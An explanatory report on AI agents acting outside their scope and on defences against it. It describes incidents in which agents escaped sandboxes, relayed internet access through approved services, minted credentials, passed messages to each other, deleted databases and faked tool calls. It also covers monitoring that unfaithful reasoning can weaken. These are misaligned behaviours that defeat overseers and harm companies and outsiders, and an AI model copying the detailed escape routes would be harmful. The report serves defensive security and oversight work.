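EMA produced the survey for Cequence Security, which sells security software and gains if companies worry about their agents. The answers may still be accurate, but a sponsor can influence the choice of questions and which results get the most attention. The phrase "outside their intended scope" is also broad enough that one respondent might count an agent that opened the wrong folder, while another might count only one that deleted a database. Mascellino does not give the exact question or define "measurable impact".

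*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a figure from Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. This claim is stronger because the agent reportedly affected the business or its customers. But an effect on customers could be a late reply or a data breach, and "gone rogue" is no more precise than "out of scope". The figure deserves little weight without the number of firms surveyed and the question they answered.

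Even a well-worded survey of this type could not give a failure rate, because it counts companies and not tasks. Suppose that an agent acts out of scope once in every 100,000 tasks, that each company runs 100,000 tasks a year and that the failures are independent. The share of companies with at least one case in a year is then

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

If agents failed once in every 1,000 tasks and each company ran 1,000 tasks, the share would also be about 63%. Two failure rates that differ by a factor of a hundred would therefore produce the same share. The share would rise as companies gave their agents more work, even if the agents were becoming safer.

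The true share of affected companies could also be higher than 65%. In the EMA survey, 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days. Such companies can easily miss it when an agent acts outside its scope. Seven of the 202 said they most often learned of such actions from a customer or partner.

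The survey is more useful on the companies' own controls, which respondents are better placed to know. 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least privilege. Only 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so even a response within minutes might have been too late.

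A count per model response would be a better measure of frequency. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists some results from the company's monitoring. The model circumvented a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than one in 500,000. An agent may produce a hundred responses in one task, so the first limit would allow a circumvention in up to about one such task in a hundred. These rates also exclude any incidents that the monitoring failed to detect.

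### What an ordinary operator should expect

A company that uses agents heavily should expect frequent small out-of-scope actions and ordinary mistakes. Most will do no harm, and many will go unnoticed. They tend to start with obstacles that every company has, such as an expired password or a missing file. They do not require an advanced model. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the police tip, belongs to Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line.

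Losing a live database should be rare at any one company, but the same small errors can cause it when an agent has broad access. At the invoicing company, an agent that misreads a ticket could take the product offline for every customer, because its cloud key can delete servers. If the key could only restart one server, the same mistake would cause a short interruption. The company can't do much about how often the model misreads tickets, but it can restrict the key right away.

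Takeovers by prompt injection are different because their frequency depends on attackers and on who can give the agent text to read. Any GitHub user could send text to Cline's agent, but an agent that reads only internal documents is much less exposed.

Serious attacks on outsiders should also be rare when agents do routine work. The exception is a company that uses agents to test its own security. Its situation closely matches the July incidents because it gives the agents hacking tasks, may need a model with fewer cyber restrictions, and may leave the agents connected to the internet.

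Some failures depend on how capable the model is. It was mostly OpenAI's unreleased model that found unknown flaws, broke out of a sandbox and organised hundreds of other agents. An operator's agents can gain more of these abilities when it accepts its provider's next model, even if it didn't choose that model for them.

However, more capable models are not always more likely to misuse their abilities. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as tests, including a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in that exercise about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour on real systems could therefore be better or worse.

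Models also respond differently to being told the limits. When Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that no one had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. An instruction that restrains one model may therefore have little effect on its replacement.

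## How can an agent's access be limited?

Systems outside the model enforce access limits, so the limits apply whichever model an agent runs on. A company can build them in six layers: listing its agents, giving each one an identity, granting permissions only for the current task, isolating the code that agents run, restricting outbound access, and hardening the services that agents share.

The layers deal with different failures. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) separates containment failures, in which an agent defeats security controls, from authority failures, in which it goes beyond its task using access it already has. OpenAI's incident was a containment failure, and AISI's was an authority failure. A stronger sandbox would not have helped PocketOS either, because its agent deleted the database with a working token.

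### An inventory of agents

An organisation can only restrict agents it knows about. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 68% of organisations reported high confidence that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. In another survey it published, only 21% kept a real-time register of agents. A useful register records where each agent runs, which systems it can access, what credentials it holds, and who approved and owns it.

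Oswal and Cadeddu put discovery first among the five "primitives" of their title. The other four are identity, governance (deciding whether to allow an action before it happens), attestation (keeping a record that outsiders can verify) and supply chain (knowing what an agent is made of). Discovery comes first because a company can only check an agent's identity, decide on its request or record the outcome if the agent presents itself. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that dropping any one of the five leaves a gap the others can't close, though they don't claim that the five are enough.

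To find unlisted agents, they suggest comparing the code that creates agents, the programs actually running, and the credentials the company has issued. A running program whose credential appears in no code needs attention, while code that nobody ever ran is harmless. Refused requests are another source of information. Their system refuses any type of action that no one has defined and logs the attempt so that staff can decide whether to allow it in future. The log keeps one row per type of action, because an agent may retry a refused request endlessly and fill it.

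An inventory blocks nothing by itself, and it goes out of date as soon as someone starts another agent. It can also be designed but not put into use. Oswal and Cadeddu say in their abstract that four of the five primitives are built and running, but they list discovery as partial in their status table. The code that would scan for unknown agents passes its tests, but nothing runs it.

### A separate identity for each agent

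When agents and employees share a login, the company can't cut off one agent without cutting off everyone else who uses it. The company also may not know which of them acted. More than two-thirds of organisations surveyed could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*. The survey had 228 responses, and Aembit, which sells identity software, paid for it and helped write the questions.

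*Back to the Future*, a post from the American standards agency NIST, traces much of the trouble to habits that security teams have fought for decades. Staff share their own passwords with agents, or give them keys that stay valid for months. Many of these keys work for anyone who has them, and people leave them in configuration files and logs.

Companies can instead issue credentials automatically. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the platform checks facts about a running agent that the agent can't choose, such as where it runs, and gives it a credential that expires within minutes. To revoke the credential, the company stops renewing it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities, such as agents, service accounts and tokens, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, so doing this by hand would be impractical.

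Bhushan also proposes keeping reusable credentials away from the model. A separate program, the broker, holds the key, checks each request and attaches a short-lived credential before forwarding it. A malicious ticket might still trick the agent into making a bad request, but it can't make the agent reveal a key that was never in its prompt.

Some design questions are still open. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task.

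Short-lived credentials stop working as a defence if an agent steals the means of making them. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents in a new test found an encrypted signing key, and the material to decrypt it, which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read. The new agents used the key to make administrator credentials, and could replace any that expired.

The main drawback is that every agent needs a helper program running alongside it to fetch and renew its credential. Oswal and Cadeddu call this the largest obstacle to adoption they have met.

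### Permissions that last only for the task

An identity shows which agent is requesting access, and permissions determine what it gets. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe just-in-time provisioning and zero standing privilege. With just-in-time provisioning, an agent receives access when a task needs it and loses it automatically when the task ends. This results in zero standing privilege, which means the agent holds no access between tasks, so an attacker who compromises it during that time gains no access.

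Permissions also have to cover the details of an action. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the agent sends each proposed action to a policy service. The service checks relevant details, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment, and refuses any action that no rule allows. The company has to write its own list of action types, because a vendor can't predict what every customer's agents will do.

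Access tends to spread when agents pass work to sub-agents and tools, as they often do. Bhushan's rule is that authority should narrow at every step. If the maintenance agent can read one repository and starts a sub-agent to search for an error message, the sub-agent should be able to read no more than that repository.

An agent with narrow permissions can still do harm within its task. Alexey Grigorev's agent had a legitimate reason to delete cloud systems but deleted the wrong ones. NIST notes that a strictly limited agent may also find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. Narrowing an agent's permissions therefore achieves little if the company's repositories contain many old passwords.

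Each check adds a network round trip, a policy decision and a database write before the agent can act. If the policy service goes down, every agent that depends on it has to stop. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this because a control that lets everything through during an outage wouldn't protect the company if something went wrong. They also report that the first controlled agent takes several times as much code as an uncontrolled one, though later agents take much less. They concede that simple checks inside the agent's own program are enough if it has a short, fixed list of actions and there are no outside parties to convince.

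### Isolated execution

A sandbox isolates an agent's code from the host machine, other agents' files and any credentials stored nearby. A container is a type of sandbox that uses fewer resources than a virtual machine but shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel isn't enough to give an agent access to the host.

The difference mattered at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents noticed that the machine running an Artifactory container had a publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel. They downloaded an existing attack, adapted it and took control of the machine, from which they could move through the connected systems. Patching the kernel promptly might have prevented the takeover. A virtual machine does not guarantee containment either, since an agent had already taken over the one around its sandbox on 9 July.

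More often, a sandbox fails because the important action happens outside it. The maintenance agent's commands run in a sandbox, but its server-control tool sends instructions to the live cloud account. The agent can therefore delete a server with a key the company gave it, however strong the sandbox is.

Virtual machines take longer to start and use more memory than containers. The larger drawback may be inconvenience. Many developers like to run agents on their own laptops, with their own files and logins available, and isolation removes that access.

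### Restricted outbound access and indirect routes

Restricting an agent's outbound network access makes it harder for the agent to attack outsiders, send data out or fetch hostile instructions. The usual method is to block every destination except the few the task requires. A firewall outside the agent's machine should enforce these limits, so that an agent that takes over the machine can't change them.

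An agent with no direct internet access can still reach the internet through a service that has it, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory. If a flaw in a package service lets the agent choose the download address, the service will fetch any page on the internet and return the contents. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery. The firewall doesn't block it because the agent is contacting an approved service, and that service is allowed online.

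OpenAI's agents could fetch web pages to read them, but they also found a way to run code outside their environment and see the results. They packed a small web page, including a script, into a very long web address and had a public screenshot service open it. The script collected data from other sites and wrote it onto the page. The service returned a picture of the page, from which the agents read the data.

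An approved website can also become a relay. On 26 May, agents in other OpenAI research were allowed to use the web through a central service called WebCache. They found leaked Hugging Face tokens, used them to set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service, and sent a Google search through it. Any site that runs users' programs can relay traffic this way, so a short list of approved sites may in practice give an agent access to most of the internet.

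To find such routes, a company has to list what an agent can reach, then what each of those systems can reach, and continue until nothing new turns up. For the maintenance agent, the list includes the package registry and, less obviously, the code repository. Many companies automatically test proposed code changes on a build server, which may have internet access and its own credentials. An agent that can propose a change can therefore run code on that server. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face, where their draft code change made the build system send a signal to an outside address.

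The support desk is an outbound route as well. An agent that posts replies to customers can post the source code in a reply.

Tight limits on outbound connections disrupt ordinary work because an agent that can't open a supplier's documentation, for example, has to guess. Someone also has to review requests for new destinations, and if that takes days, staff will look for ways around the limits.

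### Hardened shared services

Package services, build servers and note stores are useful because many agents can reach them, but agents can also use this shared access to pass messages or break out of containment. The first step in hardening these services is to remove functions that agents do not need. An agent that only installs packages needs only read access, so it should not be able to create folders or upload files. A separate process can copy approved packages into the service, so the service needs no internet connection that an agent could use to relay traffic.

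Unknown flaws and contaminated content remain problems. From 9 July, an agent at OpenAI exploited a flaw in how Artifactory stored container images, the ready-made systems that sandboxes start from. The agent used the flaw to save an image it controlled under the name of a trusted one. Any test that then requested the trusted image could have run the agent's version instead. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

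Oswal and Cadeddu's supply-chain primitive is meant to address the danger that someone replaces part of an agent. The agent would still pass identity checks, and its requests would still look normal. The parts include things that ordinary software checks overlook, such as the written description of a tool that the model reads before deciding whether to call it. Changing that description can change the agent's behaviour without altering any code. Oswal and Cadeddu's own control system doesn't yet check for replaced parts while agents run.

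A hardened package service causes delays because staff have to approve new packages. If staff fall behind, agents will build with old versions that have known flaws.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, after it realised its tests were connected to the attack, OpenAI blocked all outbound access from the research environment and required every job there to run in a small virtual machine. It cut the agents off from Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. It also deleted private links to WebCache and stopped jobs from creating public entry points into its network, as agents had done the day before.

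OpenAI's permanent design limits research jobs to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk jobs are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service for specific workflows. Their code must run in virtual machines behind two separate network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster. Further controls are meant to prevent a job, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, and regularly using its own models to attack the set-up. It has also expanded monitoring and shutdown controls.

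These changes address the design fault that the early July repairs left in place. However, OpenAI described much of the work as still under way in August and gave no test results. The cached service may also be vulnerable, since agents already turned WebCache into a relay in May. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

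### Why layers must fail independently

OpenAI's report calls for several overlapping controls that are independent of one another, and simple arithmetic shows why independence matters so much. Suppose that an agent has to get past three layers and that each one fails to stop it 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 attempts.

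Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of some shared cause that disables all three at once. The chance becomes

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.000125) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1%.

The shared cause makes a complete failure about 80 times as likely. A fourth layer of the same quality would cut the chance of complete failure to one in 160,000 if the layers failed independently, but would leave it at about 1% if they shared a cause of failure. A company in that position should look for the shared cause before it buys another product.

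The percentages are invented, and the calculation understates the risk from real agents. If 700 agents each tried once to get through the three independent layers, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 8%, and that agent could then tell the others how to do it.

At OpenAI, Artifactory was a shared cause of weakness in both the sandboxes and the network controls. At an ordinary company, the cause might be a single administrator account that manages the sandboxes, the firewall and the logs. It might also be an assumption, such as the one at both Anthropic and Irregular that the test machines were offline.

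Layers can also fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their own components, meant to verify records, checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed it as ready. The status was based on the absence of errors, and the component found none because it was disconnected. The remedy is to send each layer something it should refuse and confirm that it does.

### The maintenance agent with less access

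The invoicing company could cut its agent's access as follows.

| Tool | Original access | Worst case | Reduced access | Worst case now | Work it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk | Reads tickets, posts replies | Sends secrets to a customer | Reads one assigned ticket, drafts a reply for a person to send | A person sends a bad reply | Answer customers overnight |
| Code repository | Every repository | Plants code in any product; finds old passwords | One repository per ticket; a person approves changes | A harmful change gets past the reviewer | Fix faults that span repositories |
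| Command line | A user account in a sandbox | Escapes to the host machine | A new virtual machine per ticket, with no stored secrets | Ruins a disposable machine, unless it escapes | Run tests on live data |
| Package installer | The public registry | Installs a malicious package | A read-only internal copy of approved packages | An approved package proves malicious | Use a new package at once |
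| Server control | A shared key that can delete servers | Deletes the live product | Its own credential, which can restart one server twice an hour | Two short interruptions an hour | Recover other servers |
| Notes | A permanent store | A false note misleads later repairs | Notes that expire with the ticket | A false note misleads one repair | Learn from past tickets |

In the earlier example of the ticket about slow invoices, the policy service blocks the agent if it misreads the ticket and tries to restart the wrong server. If the agent traces the delay to a supplier, it can't search the other repositories for the supplier's password, and it has no network route to the supplier's system. Both of those protections would have to fail before the agent could break into that system.

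The malicious ticket is harder to deal with because an attacker can still use it to get the agent to propose harmful code. If the reviewer misses that code, it reaches every customer in the next release. Reduced access makes this less likely but no less serious. The company also has to run its automatic tests on a build server with no secrets and no internet access, or the agent could use a proposed change to escape before anyone reviews it.

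Limiting an agent's access also limits the work it can do. An agent restricted to one repository has to pass a fault that spans two to a developer, and if a server it can't access fails at night, it can only wake an engineer.

### Agents that meet across organisations

The company controls all of this because it runs the whole system. It no longer does if the agent starts negotiating repairs with a supplier's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Each setting leaves any single operator with fewer of the useful controls than the one before.

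The invoicing company can't inspect the supplier's agent or read its logs. The two agents may use the word "authorised" in different senses. If the maintenance agent accepts a paid repair or sends over customer data, the company can't undo this alone. It has to ask the supplier, or rely on a contract or a court, while the agents keep acting at machine speed.

Malicious instructions can also spread between companies when each agent that reads them passes them on. Each company sees only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours. The other side can also persuade an agent to leave the approved channel, for example by following a link to a different service. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated this by getting an OpenClaw agent to open a Telegram connection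 to a bot the attacker controlled.

An operator can, on its own, restrict its agent to listed services, treat any address the other side supplies as information rather than an instruction, and require a person's approval before an irreversible commitment. It can also have a second agent with no permissions rephrase incoming text, so that a successful prompt injection reaches an agent that can't act on it. Other measures, such as shared definitions, joint tests and periods in which either side can cancel, need an agreement between the two sides.

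Sometimes an operator has little reason to want a control. Pricing agents may learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable and settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms (not language models). The sellers gained at their customers' expense, so the marketplace or a regulator has to monitor the agents.

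On the open internet, even recognising an agent is difficult. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien want governments to support persistent, verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. These would help with agents whose operators cooperate. An attacker's agent would presumably lack one, but a service could refuse to deal with it for that reason.

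### Do tight limits make agents useless?

Limiting an agent can make it less useful, a worry reflected in the title of Townsend (2026), *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*. A company buys an agent because it can work out its own steps, and every limit removes some of them. Reid and colleagues describe risk assessors who won't approve a system whose actions they can't list, so many agents never get beyond the trial stage. Those that do often have such tight limits that they can handle only narrow, procedural tasks.

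An agent's limits can vary with the consequences of each action. A maintenance agent, for example, could read logs freely, because a mistake there does no harm. It could propose code without asking, because a review follows. It could restart one server at a time, up to a fixed rate, but never delete one. The limit on each action depends on how many people it affects, whether the company can reverse it, and whether it affects anyone outside the company.

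In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that found so many unknown agents, 53% of companies already let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones. But when an agent went beyond its scope, only 11% blocked the action automatically, while 38% asked a person to approve it and 24% required a log entry. Logging an action afterwards is weak protection where records are incomplete. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 49% of organisations can audit every agent action, although 70% let agents act without human sign-off.

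Grading actions by consequence, so that only the riskier ones need a person's approval, has two weaknesses. Small actions can add up, as when an agent reads a thousand customer records one at a time, each with permission. The person may also have started approving the riskier actions without reading the requests. NIST compares this to attacks in which a criminal sends login prompts until the victim taps "approve". One remedy it mentions is to have the person approve a plan for the whole task at the start. This works best if the agent's permissions cover only that plan, because an agent that meets an obstacle may abandon it.

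Reid and colleagues also raise the possibility of widening an agent's access as it builds up a good record, as a firm would with an apprentice. They note, however, that an AI can't be held to account as an apprentice can. The record may also stop being a guide to the agent's behaviour when the provider replaces the model.

The objection is weak for narrow, repetitive work, because the agent rarely needs the access it loses. It is stronger for emergencies, because an agent that can rebuild the whole live system at three in the morning must also have enough access to destroy it. The invoicing company has to choose between taking that risk and paying an engineer to be on call.

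## Can monitoring and shutdown controls stop an agent in time?

An agent can misuse whatever access it keeps, so its operator also has to notice misuse and stop it. How quickly the operator must act depends on the harm. PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, and only a check before the command ran could have saved it. The attack on Hugging Face took days, which gave people many chances to stop it.

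Operators have four main ways to catch an agent that goes wrong.

| Mechanism | What it sees | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The proposed action and any explanation shown with it | Before the action | Actions that need no approval; dangers the request doesn't show |
| Review model | The proposed action and the history of the task | Before the action | Actions outside its remit; harm spread over many ordinary steps |
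| Reasoning monitoring | The text the model writes as it works, usually with its actions | Often minutes later | Intentions the model doesn't write down |
| Security alerts | Network traffic, logins and changes to systems | After the action | Valid credentials used in ordinary ways |

### Human approval

The operator lists the actions that need approval. When the model requests one of them, the harness holds the tool call and shows it to a person. If the person agrees, the harness runs the call; otherwise it reports the refusal to the model, which carries on with the task and may try something else.

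A person who approves an agent's actions can judge only what the request shows. Alexey Grigorev read the command that destroyed his course platform and let it run, because the command didn't show that the agent had loaded the wrong record. He might have refused if the request had listed everything the command would delete.

The other problem is volume. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, called the law of requisite variety. It holds that a controller needs at least as many responses as the system it controls has ways to go wrong. They turn this into a condition for human oversight:

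human capacity × amplification ≥ variety of the agents' behaviour at its peak.

Amplification comes from tools that let one person oversee more, such as a filter that passes on only the risky requests. The variety of an agent's behaviour has no agreed unit, but the number of requests is a rough measure. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes, so one reviewer can do 240 in an eight-hour day. If the company's agents make 12,000 tool calls a day, the filters have to settle 98% of them. If the filters pass on more than 240, the reviewer either falls behind or stops reading the requests. Telukunta and colleagues call oversight "ceremonial" when the reviewer stops reading, and the 93% acceptance rate among Claude Code's users suggests that this is common.

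### A second model that reviews actions

A model can review an agent's tool calls without tiring as a human reviewer would. The harness sends it the proposed call with some context, and the model allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a check of this kind, which the company built after its July incidents. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task matters because an agent that is blocked once tends to look for another route. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

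The classifier acts early enough to prevent harm if it recognises the attempt. But it may miss some attempts, as Anthropic's checker for Claude Code did when it let some real overreach through.

A reviewer also needs to know what the agent may do. Anthropic asks outside testers to give their monitor the scope of the exercise, including the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. The agent's own prompt should state the same limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access can turn out to be false, as it did in Anthropic's tests.

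OpenAI tested its auto-review mode on fixed records of the attack, so the good result can't show how the agents would have reacted to a block. They might have found a route that the reviewer did not recognise. But blocking one early step might also have prevented everything that followed, so a reviewer that misses some actions could still be good enough.

Auto-review also skips tool calls that need no elevated permissions, so it might have missed the message board that the agents built from folder names.

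### Reasoning monitoring

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can detect when an ordinary action has a bad purpose. For example, creating a folder in a package service looks harmless unless the agent's reasoning shows that the folder's name is a message to other agents. OpenAI's monitoring system checks the available reasoning, together with tool actions and sequences of activity, for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round safeguards.

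OpenAI had a system like this before the attack, but it focused more on the coding agents that staff used than on research workloads. The company has since extended it to the training and testing of its frontier models. It estimates that the current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This, too, is a company's judgement in hindsight. Even if it is right, a day might not have been enough to protect everyone. The agents first ran code in the application on Modal about 44 hours before they got their first data from a Hugging Face worker. An alert 30 hours before the breach would have protected Hugging Face but come too late for Modal's customer. METR reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

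An ordinary operator can monitor an agent's reasoning only if the operator's provider shares the reasoning text. Without that text, the operator can still monitor the agent's actions, but it loses the early warning it would get when the agent states an intention in its reasoning.

### When the reasoning leaves things out

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as the model writes down what it is doing, and training can weaken that habit. If training penalises signs of cheating in the written reasoning as well as cheating itself, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by mentioning its cheating less.

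Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which Google accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to this pressure. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its cheating could therefore have caught at most about 89 of every 100 cases at the start and about 64 at the end.

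In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The run was small and was not used in any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. It found that several faults in its set-up had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the model's reasoning. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, and that later models could partly inherit the misleading style. It adds that Anthropic's risk report does not currently rely much on monitoring the model's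 reasoning.

New model designs may cause the same difficulty without any accident. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI is using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. The report had not found this to be a problem in practice with OpenAI's Astra model.

An operator who sees alarming reasoning in an agent therefore has good reason to stop it, but seeing none is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

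### Conventional security alerts

Ordinary security tools monitor traffic, logins and system changes, and they work regardless of what the model writes. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, one such tool correctly alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

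There were other warnings. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, as well as forbidden internet access. Another alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of Artifactory. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI's tools had detected the problem and its staff had understood part of it, but nobody had connected the findings.

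Misbehaviour is hard to detect partly because it can look like normal work. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks, so scanning there doesn't signal a problem. It would stand out at an ordinary company, where a support agent has no reason to scan anything. But if that agent uses a valid credential to delete a database, as at PocketOS, the deletion looks much like routine maintenance by an administrator.

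### False alarms and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when the people it pages don't respond.

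The rule is an improvement because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but its effect still depends on what counts as a false positive. On 27 June, the staff knew what had caused the alert and that the activity was real, but judged it tolerable. A team could make the same decision under the new rule if it accepted "it's only the test" as an explanation.

Together, the two periods allow up to an hour between the first sign and a pause. That would have been soon enough to help at Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from one worker to administrator-level access, but too late to help PocketOS. Actions that can do irreversible harm in seconds need a check before they run, and the 30-minute rule is for slower attacks.

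Whether staff can keep to such a rule depends on how many false alarms they get. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor catches nine of those but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Staff then get about 509 alerts a day, of which nine are real. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take more than 250 hours. The company would have to pause agents constantly or, more likely, staff would start dismissing alerts.

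Anthropic had a similar problem when it checked its training environments for faults. By spring 2026, automated checks were flagging problems faster than people could deal with them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

If a monitor flags the invoicing company's maintenance agent at night, the company can pause it, and only a few tickets wait until morning. A company whose agent approves card payments would lose sales with every pause, so it needs a more accurate monitor or a person who can take over.

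### What a shutdown has to reach

Many companies can monitor an agent but not stop it. In TechInformed, Kiteworks security chief Frank Balonis describes a survey by his company. Between 56% and 59% of organisations had measures such as monitoring and human oversight, but only 37% to 40% had containment measures such as kill switches. Six in ten could not terminate a misbehaving agent quickly. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it benefits from such findings. However, they are consistent with the EMA survey, in which over half of companies needed hours to contain an agent.

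The quickest step for a company that rents its model is to disable the API key the harness uses to call the model. Without the model, the agent can't choose another action. But commands already running will continue, and so will any program the agent has left on another machine.

The company then has to revoke the agent's credentials, including any it acquired. Revoking them once may not be enough. Four days after OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials in July, agents got the rebuilt Artifactory to issue new access tokens that were valid for a year. The agents also held leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users. OpenAI could not revoke these itself and had to ask Hugging Face to replace them.

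Cutting off an agent's network access prevents it from using credentials that the company can't revoke. The cut has to cover every route, direct and indirect, or the agent may switch to one that is still open. *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes a November test in which blocking individual routes did not stop about 40 agents from reaching a real website.

A shutdown also has to cover every agent involved. The attack on Hugging Face continued after all its main coordinators had stopped. OpenAI is developing tools to halt test workloads by workload type, agent type or task, so that responders don't have to find each agent separately. At the invoicing company, one command should stop all maintenance agents and any sub-agents they have started. This requires an inventory that records which agents belong together.

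Sometimes it is best to pause access to the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

An operator who stops every running agent may still leave in place what a later agent needs to continue their work, such as the accounts that agents at AISI passed on to later runs. The operator should therefore check scheduled jobs, shared notes, new accounts and programs running elsewhere before restarting anything.

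The main argument against stopping an agent instantly is that it may leave actions half-finished. If the maintenance agent is moving invoices to a new database when it loses access, some invoices may end up in both databases and others in neither. Companies can reduce this danger by having agents make changes in units that either finish completely or are automatically reversed, though some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Logging each step before it starts also helps, because a person can then see where the agent stopped.

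Operators need two kinds of stop. An orderly stop blocks new actions but lets the agent finish its current unit of work, which suits a mistake inside the company. An immediate stop may damage the operator's own database, but it is better when the agent is attacking someone else, because the attack harms people outside the company. The company has to decide in advance who may order each kind of stop, and it can only find out how long each takes by running a drill.

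### Inside the agent or outside it?

Security specialists disagree about where these controls belong. Gadi Evron runs the security company Knostic and led the Cloud Security Alliance's emergency briefing on the Hugging Face attack. He wants controls inside agents to watch their actions and decisions, "rather than relying on external telemetry or sandboxing" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). He says "agents find a way" because companies always have old weaknesses they have overlooked, and OpenAI's agents also found flaws nobody had known about.

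Although Mogull co-wrote the briefing, he takes nearly the opposite position in *Downwind of the Labs* (2026). He advises operators to assume that an agent is adversarial, to monitor it without relying on its own logs, and to keep a kill switch that doesn't depend on the agent policing itself.

During the attack, external controls did not recognise what the agents were doing, because the traffic to Artifactory was going to an approved service. But an agent also took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and could presumably have switched off any check running there. The investigators' transcripts contained faked tool calls too, which is a good reason not to trust a record that the agent can alter.

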